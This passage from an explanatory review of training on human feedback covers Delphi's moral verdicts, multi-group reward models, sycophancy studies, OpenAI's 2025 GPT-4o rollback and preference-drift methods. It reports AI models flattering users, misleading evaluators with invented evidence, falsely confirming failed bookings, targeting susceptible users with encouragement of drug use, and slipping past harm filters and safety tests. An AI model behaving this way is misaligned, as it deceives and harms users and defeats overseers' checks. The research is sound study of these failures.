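- According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers reported that it struggled with acts that might be illegal. They pointed out that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.
- Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable.
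- In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children was reasonable and spending $15 million was okay. Only $15 billion was wasteful.

Soon after the public website opened, visitors also found wording that produced racist and sexist verdicts, and approval of genocide. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept conditions.

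These failures are compatible with an accuracy of 92.8%. By the time of the revised first report, the public had sent Delphi more than four million queries. Even if all of them had resembled the test data, about 288,000 verdicts would have been wrong. Visitors also searched for the predictor's errors, much as a policy does, by trying unusual wording and sharing the worst results. Their examples therefore can't show how common the errors are in ordinary use.

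Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that higher accuracy would not solve the main problems. A sentence or two often omits facts that affect a judgement. The labels also mix moral verdicts with other kinds of advice. For example, Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy is about health, and its verdict that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee is about a religious rule. Talat and colleagues argue that, at best, such a model imitates the people who labelled its data, as they were when they labelled it.

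Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what particular people judge to be right, and say they do not necessarily endorse those judgements. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that outputs "it's wrong" about a new case is telling its user what to do, whatever its designers intended. The disagreement is partly about presentation, because "it's wrong" leaves out whose judgement it is. "Most of the workers we asked would disapprove" is a prediction that someone can check, and the same accuracy figure supports it much better than it supports "it's wrong".

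### Which failures more labels can repair

More labels can correct a predictor when people agree about a case but the data contain too few examples of it. Developers would have to look for such cases. In the example of the rare bad answer, a random sample would need about 100,000 labels to include it 100 times, but a developer who knew about it could collect those 100 labels directly.

Delphi's results also suggest that the choice of training cases matters. Its accuracy was 86.9% when trained on 0.1% of the data, or roughly 1,700 examples, and 93.2% when trained on the full dataset. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared training on simple cases such as "speaking" with training on a mixture that included cases such as "speaking loudly in a library". Accuracy was 89.7% with the mixture and 87.1% with simple cases alone, although the mixed dataset was one-seventh the size.

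More labels cannot supply information that the predictor never receives. If a verdict depends on whether the driver at the red light is taking someone to hospital, and the description doesn't mention it, the predictor can only learn the average verdict across both situations. A robot without a feature for laptops has the same problem. The developers have to give the predictor a fuller description or let it ask for the missing information.

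Disagreement between groups requires a different kind of model. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The best a single predictor can do is give the brief answer a 60% chance of being preferred, however many labels it learns from. A policy that maximises the predictor's output gives everyone the brief answer, so 40% of people get the one they like less. If the predictor is given each person's group as an input, it can predict every choice correctly.

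One way to represent several groups is to train a predictor $\hat r_k$ for each group $k$ and combine them for each person $u$:

$$\hat r_u(x)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\hat r_k(x)$$

The weight $w_{u,k}$ is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group $k$, and Bayes' rule can update it after every choice. Suppose two groups are equally large, and members of the first choose brief answers 90% of the time, while members of the second do so 20% of the time. If a new user chooses a brief answer, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. If they choose a brief answer again, it rises to 95%.

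Before building such a model, developers can check whether they need it by collecting many labels on the same cases. If people split 60 to 40 but each person answers consistently when asked again, they really disagree. If individuals keep changing their answers, the split is mostly noise, and modeling separate groups won't help. Developers can also train separate predictors for different criteria, such as one for helpfulness and another for following strict instructions.

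A model of several groups also needs enough labels from each group, and it can't represent people whom the developers never asked. Another million judgements from educated white Americans would do little to help Delphi predict how people elsewhere judge the same acts. Even with labels from everyone, the model would solve the problem only where each person can receive a different answer. If a single rule applies to several groups, such as a rule for what a public chatbot refuses to discuss, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each group's judgement.

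## Training on users' approval, and the flattery that wins it (2023 to 2026)

Even a predictor that is right about every prompt, person and criterion can lead a policy to give people answers that are bad for them, because people sometimes rate such answers highly. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, in which a chat assistant flatters its users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Experiments since 2023 have shown that training on human approval can increase sycophancy, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was sycophantic.

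### Exploiting the predictor or the person

A policy can get a high predicted value for a bad answer if the predictor overrates the answer, or if people do. Suppose people rate three answers to a medical question on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | True value | People's rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dry | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A string of reassuring phrases | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
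| Wrong but convincing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A policy that maximises the predicted rating will write one of the two bad answers. New ratings soon correct the prediction for the reassuring phrases, where the error is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. For the convincing answer the error is zero, so another thousand ratings from the same people would only confirm the prediction. If the initial prediction for this answer had been 0.6, new ratings would have raised it and made the policy worse.

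Fresh labels closed loopholes in the Atari games, where people could see that the exploits were bad. They would not have helped with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because the measurement bias came from people's own judgement.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that exploiting people is harder than exploiting a predictor, but does more damage. It is harder because the policy trains only on the predictor's output, so a trick has to work on both the predictor and the human evaluators. It does more damage because people who are misled don't recognise a bad answer, so they don't reject it. Developers can detect the problem with an independent measure of true value, such as a thorough software test or the verdict of experts with unlimited time.

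### Agreement in people's choices

Early evidence that people reward agreement came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
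- They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They answered less accurately when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The largest drop in accuracy was 27%, for Llama 2.
- They often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

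To test whether human choices encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter predictor trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

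When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the predictor behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful replies from best-of-n sampling when they showed the same predictor a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The predictor could evidently score truthfulness better than it did in ordinary use.

Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the user's prompt. Every model with further training dropped answers when the user objected, which the text-prediction models rarely did. When the objection named an alternative, most of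 the further-trained models gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones. Further training usually includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so this pattern alone doesn't show that human ratings caused the change.

### Wrong answers that evaluators approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes mistakes harder for people to notice. They used two tasks with answers they could check. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests for the problem, 34 on average.

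For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a predictor of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and another against a predictor of how people had judged arguments in the same kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a predictor. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward matched an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators).

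Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena predictor | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
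| Reading, task-specific predictor | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific predictor, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The policies supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

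This is strong evidence that people were exploited, because approval rose among real evaluators who had an incentive to be accurate. It applies to models with about 7 billion parameters and to evaluators in a hurry. Three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers for the reading task, which suggests that giving evaluators more time would prevent some of the mistakes.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading answers automatically, using a classifier based on a network's internal activity. This classifier had almost perfectly detected flaws planted in another model, but it did no better than chance on answers that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

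### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Paid evaluators try to judge an answer on someone else's behalf, whereas users who click thumbs-up are judging an answer to their own problem, often while upset or hoping for a particular reply. Companies get these clicks for free, which makes them attractive as training data.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a policy trains on such clicks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In every round the policy talked to simulated users, other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained the policy on especially good and bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and so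 doesn't need comparisons. The 128,000 opening situations fell into four groups:

- *Therapy.* Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The policy learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* A booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about errors. The policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded.
- *Advice.* Users were undecided about a harmful act and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks.
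- *Politics.* Users approved of agreement, and the policy learned to endorse even extreme opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Similar training had the same effect on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people with a drug problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible and made the others' feedback favour sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage drug use in those users while behaving properly with the other 98%. It identified the susceptible users from descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It could also use other differences in the descriptions.

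Even such a rare group can matter. Suppose 2% of users give 1 point for encouragement and nothing for sound advice, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02, but a policy that gives each group the response it rewards earns 1.00. The average gain over sound advice for all is only 0.02, but the reward in conversations with susceptible users rises from 0 to 1. Other users' feedback doesn't count against the change, because the policy treats them as before.

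At these rates, tests can miss the problem. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations from this policy would find about two harmful ones, and a test without any susceptible users would find none. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the trained policy scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even policies trained with only susceptible users often scored no worse.

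### Why filters and safety data fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to keep harmful conversations out of the training data by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each one. They compared a simple instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

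In the therapy and politics settings, the judge could recognise the harmful conversations and removed many of them, leaving borderline cases that it classified as harmless. Among these, the more encouraging or agreeable replies still earned higher ratings, and the policy learned harmful behaviour from them.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations. The policy then began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who drops the plan never finds out that the tool failed. The judge often missed this tactic because it looks like ordinary conversation.

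The researchers also mixed in comparisons from two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did make the model look safer by improving its scores on the public tests, whose prompts are more like ordinary safety examples than like a conversation with a susceptible user.

All the users were simulated, so the experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. They expect the targeting to be less of a problem with paid labellers, because a policy then usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

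### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already used approval from ChatGPT's users, and in spring 2025 it gave this feedback more influence. It finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

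OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published within days, attributes the behaviour to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI adjusts a model using several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

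Neither account gives the weights, but an invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks score them 0.4 and 0.8. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.56. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. The order changes when clicks make up a third of the reward, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

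Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no general problem, and people seemed to like the update in *A/B tests*, which give a new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

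The A/B test was a poor check on the new signal because it measured much the same thing: thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, an update that flatters them does well in both training and the test. The expert testers provided the only independent assessment, but they had no number to compare with the other results.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's accounts are first-hand evidence about the release process but weaker evidence about the cause, since they describe no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

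### Measurements since the rollback

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. The company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. Outside researchers also found improvements. A team from City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

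According to the Argentine newspaper El Día, a joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 found that some models from both companies questioned a simulated user's apparent delusions at first but later endorsed them.

Sycophancy has not clearly declined across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and finds that all of them gave more considerations in support of the user than against, with a small but not statistically significant upward trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically reliable but small, and 3.0 only returned to about the level of 2.0.

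These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because they measure different behaviour. A model can get better at handling delusions and still take the user's side in everyday advice. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy. A two-thirds reduction on one measure is therefore hard to compare with a flat trend on another. They also criticised the field for not studying whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

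### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a predictor makes a policy agree more often with users who are wrong. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training.

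As in standard RLHF, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\kappa\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. The optimisation strength $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\kappa$. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\kappa\hat r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the others, the share of agreeing answers after training is

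$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When $\kappa$ is small, $e^{\kappa\hat r}$ is approximately $1+\kappa\hat r$, and the change simplifies to

$$\text{change in agreement}\;\approx\;\kappa\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the average predicted reward of agreeing answers minus that of the others. If 40% of answers agree with the user and agreement earns 0.3 more on average, the initial rise is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072 per unit of optimisation strength. At $\kappa=0.5$ the share of agreeing answers rises by about 3.6 percentage points, to 43.6%.

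Stronger optimisation has a much larger effect. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.3 higher than every other answer, the share reaches 47% at $\kappa=1$ and 93% at $\kappa=10$.

If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and weak optimisation changes little. A starting share of 1% at first rises by only 0.3 percentage points per unit of $\kappa$. Stronger optimisation can still produce a large change, and at $\kappa=10$ the share is 17%. This may help to explain why Yao's team found that models rarely gave in to objections before further training and regularly did so afterwards.

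The average reward can also be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose all correcting answers earn 0, while 90% of agreeing answers earn −0.5 and 10% earn 2, so agreement earns −0.25 on average. If 40% of answers agree at first, weak optimisation ($\kappa=0.1$) lowers that share to 39.5%, but strong optimisation ($\kappa=1$) raises it to 46%, because the few agreeing answers that earn 2 then outweigh the other agreeing answers.

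### Where the extra reward comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap $\Delta$ to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. For each such pair, the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer equal the difference in scores that would explain their choices under the Bradley-Terry model. If the model fits people's preferences perfectly, the average of these log-odds equals $\Delta$.

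A gap of 0.3 means that people choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time. In the earlier example, that slight preference was enough to raise the policy's rate of agreement from 40% to 93%.

Training can push against agreement even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons, because the strength of people's preferences matters too. If people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so agreement gets a slightly lower reward on average.

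Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the shared belief matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They predict that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic policies than training on ratings by independent labellers, but they have not tested this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

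To see how common the gap is, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, agreement increased with the number of candidates on these prompts and decreased on the rest, as the theory predicts. This could explain why Sharma's team saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall under the same predictor.

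The formulas assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The test is good evidence for the direction of the change on simple factual questions, where a correction is easy to define. It doesn't cover personal advice, or the praise and emotional support that made the GPT-4o update notorious.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction to the reward. On prompts with a false belief, training subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every agreeing answer:

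$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\hat r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 otherwise. In the example where every agreeing answer earns 0.3 more, the penalty is 0.3 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 40%. If agreement already earns less, the penalty is zero. The researchers prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. Training can therefore keep as much as possible of what the model learns from the predictor about other qualities. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

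To apply the penalty, developers need to know which prompts express a false belief. Otherwise, the penalty would also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. Developers also need a detector that recognises agreement in any answer the policy might write. This is difficult when a user only implies an opinion, or when an answer leaves a mistake uncorrected without explicitly agreeing with it. The detector becomes part of the reward, so the policy can exploit the detector's errors too, for example by expressing agreement in a form the detector misses.

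Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the practical version uses a single value of $\lambda$, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a policy with their version, so it is unknown how much of RLHF's benefit it would preserve in practice.

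### Flattering advice in eleven models

Many questions people ask chatbots have no correct answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined advice about personal conflicts and other social situations. It measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took a clear position.

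| Material | People's approval | Models' approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher than people's |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | Not given | 47% |

The 48% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its distance from the human rate of 39%. The overall result, that models approved "49% more often than humans", is probably also in percentage points. The rate for people is 0% because of how the posts were chosen. Reddit's users may have unusual standards, but the result held when the researchers used other people's judgements as the baseline.

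Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The approving chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

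After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point (25%) higher on a 7-point scale of being in the right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor telling participants that it came from an AI significantly changed these effects.

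Participants also rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted their source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. In the live conversations the difference in quality ratings was 0.46 points, and a predictor trained on those ratings would learn to score approving replies higher by that amount. Someone who never finds out that an apology would have saved a friendship has no reason to rate the approving advice lower.

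The study compared approving replies with critical ones and included no neutral replies, because participants tended to read those as approval. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. All participants lived in the United States, and the researchers recorded intentions and letters but not whether anyone later made up with the other person. The effects may also depend on the kind of decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic than any commercial model did not polarise participants' choices. Cheng and colleagues measured people's views right after one conversation, so their results don't show whether repeated flattery changes what people want from an assistant.

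## When people's preferences change, or are changed by the system (2020 to 2026)

A user who enjoys flattering answers today may want frank ones next year, or may come to expect more flattery because an assistant keeps supplying it. In both cases, a predictor trained on the user's old responses no longer matches the new ones. Before retraining it, developers have to find out what has changed and decide whether the new responses are a better guide than the old ones.

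### Four sources of drift

Suppose the average rating of a chat assistant's answers falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over six months. There are four possible reasons:

- *People changed their minds.* They used to like long explanations and now find them tedious.
- *The labellers or their instructions changed.* If strict labellers give an average of 0.50 and lenient ones 0.75, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.60 when the share of strict labellers rises from 20% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind.
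- *The cases changed.* Users now ask harder questions, or the policy writes different answers. People may also judge an answer against what the system usually produces, as the trainers of the virtual dog did.
- *The system influenced people.* Months of answers from the assistant have changed what its users expect.

Developers can tell these causes apart by keeping some things constant. Stiennon's team regularly asked labellers to compare summaries from the same two sources. In the example, developers could have labellers rate the same set of old answers every month. If those ratings stay the same while the overall average falls, the cases have changed. If those ratings fall but the original labellers rate as before, the pool of labellers has changed. If the same people rate the same answers lower under the same instructions, they have changed their minds. To find out whether the system caused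 this, developers also need ratings from similar people who haven't used it.

### The cost of following a moving reference

A predictor that keeps learning can follow a moving reference, but it has to trade delay against noise. Take the delta rule with a single feature equal to 1 and a learning rate $\alpha$. The true value rises by $c$ between one response and the next, and each response contains independent noise $n_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If $d_t$ is the true value minus the prediction, one update changes it to

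$$d_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,d_t+c-\alpha\,n_t$$

The update removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, and the movement of the reference adds $c$. On average the gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, so the prediction settles at a distance of $c/\alpha$ behind the reference. The noise makes the gap vary around this average. Its variance $V$ has to satisfy $V=(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives

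$$V=\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

A higher learning rate shortens the lag but lets in more noise, as the table shows for $c=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$. The last column combines lag and noise as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Learning rate | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
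| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best learning rate here is about 0.07. If the reference moved eight times as fast, the best rate would be almost four times as high. Developers rarely know the speed in advance, and it may differ between people and between features. A frozen predictor has a learning rate of zero, so its gap grows by 0.01 with each response and reaches 1 after 100 responses.

The same trade-off applies when developers retrain a predictor on stored labels. Old labels reduce noise but pull the predictions towards what people used to think. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the labels from all rounds, but their gold predictor never changed. If people's preferences had changed between rounds, the oldest labels would have been partly wrong.

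When preferences drift in a regular way, a system can correct old ratings and keep using them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (Naghdi and Baheri, 2026) estimates the speed of the drift from recent data and adds the expected change to each old rating. With a drift of 0.01 per round, a rating of 0.5 from 20 rounds ago counts as 0.7. Older ratings also get less weight, because the drift estimate is less reliable over longer periods.

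In simulations with steady drift, this method's total regret was 14% lower than that of the best method that simply forgot old data. When preferences followed a repeating cycle, its regret was 50% lower than that of the best alternative, a standard method that kept all old data, because it relied mainly on ratings from the same point in earlier cycles. Keeping more old data improved the results with the correction but worsened them without it. People's tastes probably change less regularly than the simulated ones, and a system that extrapolates a steady trend will overshoot when the trend stops.

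### PEARL's selective forgetting

Often only some people's preferences change, and only in some respects. Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to brief ones still wants accurate answers. A system that discards all its old labels has to learn the preference for accuracy again. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses prediction errors to decide what to forget.

Their system chooses one of several answers that different language models have written, shows it to the user and records a rating. It never finds out how the user would have rated the other answers. To notice that a user's taste has changed, it therefore sometimes has to try an answer with a lower predicted rating. It picks the answer with the highest value of

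$$\hat r+\gamma\,\varepsilon_u\,U$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, computed from the predictor's features much as in AdvPO. AdvPO subtracts uncertainty to keep a policy away from unfamiliar answers, whereas PEARL adds it, because trying such answers produces new labels. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the system experiments, and $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of the size of the prediction errors for user $u$. Each new error makes up 70% of this average. If a user's average is 0.1, a single error of 0.6 raises it to 0.45, and the system starts to experiment much more with that user.

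The second part of the method changes $U$ itself. Normally the uncertainty about a feature only falls as ratings accumulate. When an error is larger than the user's running average, PEARL raises the uncertainty again, but only for the features of the answer that caused the error. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 for both brevity and formality, and a user rates a brief answer 0.8 lower than predicted. With PEARL's standard settings, the uncertainty rises to about 0.13 for brevity and stays at 0.1 for formality.

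The researchers tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained the predictor on some of the ratings, then simulated a change of mind by inverting all the ratings of randomly chosen users, so that the best answer became the worst. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. Always choosing the best answer would have averaged 0.875.

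| Method | Nobody changed | Half changed | Three quarters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Online predictor, no experiments | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Frozen predictor | 0.664 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of the users' preferences had changed, the frozen predictor did worse than random choice. Most of the improvement came from simply updating the predictor. When half the users had changed, online updates added 0.060 and PEARL added another 0.040, of which 0.025 came from raising the uncertainty about particular features. Methods that discarded or discounted old data equally for all features did worse than PEARL. The best method that kept only recent data scored 0.560. Gradually discounting old data scored 0.614 with a mild discount and 0.581 with a stronger one.

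The evidence that errors are a good signal for when to forget is much weaker. A version that raised the uncertainty after every rating, whatever the size of the error, scored 0.637, only 0.004 less than PEARL. When three quarters of the users changed gradually, raising the uncertainty added 0.002 to the score.

The test also differs from ordinary use in two ways. PEARL needed repeated passes through the same interactions, and with half the users changed, its lead after the first pass was not statistically significant. Inverting all of a user's ratings reverses every preference at once, so the test includes nobody who changes their mind about brevity but still cares about accuracy.

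### PREFER's simulated shift

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) tracks changes in one person's interests. The system summarises product reviews for a particular shopper. It divides the shopper's interest among ten aspects of a product, with weights that add up to 1, and selects review sentences about the aspects with the highest weights. A language model turns these sentences into a summary, which the shopper rates.

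The system subtracts a running average of earlier ratings from the new one. If the difference is positive, it increases the weights of the aspects that the selected sentences emphasised:

$$w_k\;\propto\;w_k\,e^{\eta\,(f-b)\,z_k}$$

Here $f$ is the rating, $b$ the running average, $\eta$ the learning rate and $z_k$ the share of the selected sentences' content about aspect $k$. Suppose there are only two aspects, scent and packaging, with equal weights. The selected sentences are 80% about scent, the rating is 0.7, the running average is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. The weight of scent then rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Because the update multiplies the old weight, a weight of zero would stay at zero, so the system keeps every weight above a small minimum.

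Roy and colleagues simulated a shopper whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. The system's estimated weights followed with a lag. A version that chose sentences with some randomness gradually moved its weight to the new aspect, while one that always chose the highest-scoring sentences adapted less well. A system that keeps showing sentences about the old interest gets few ratings that could reveal the new one.

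The simulated ratings came from the same ten aspects that the system used to represent interests, which makes those interests easier to track. When an independent language model played the shopper, with no deliberate shift in interests, learning from feedback raised the average rating by only 0.02. In a study, 61 people chose the personalised summary over a generic one in 70% of comparisons. The personalised summaries matched a scenario that participants were given, so the study shows that such summaries can be useful but doesn't test whether the system can follow a real change of interest.

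### What a large error leaves open

A large prediction error can mean that a person's preferences have changed, but noise can cause large errors too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a user's preferences have changed, and that large errors occur in 50% of ratings after a change and 5% without one. By Bayes' rule, one large error raises the probability of a change from 2% to 17%, and a second raises it to 67%.

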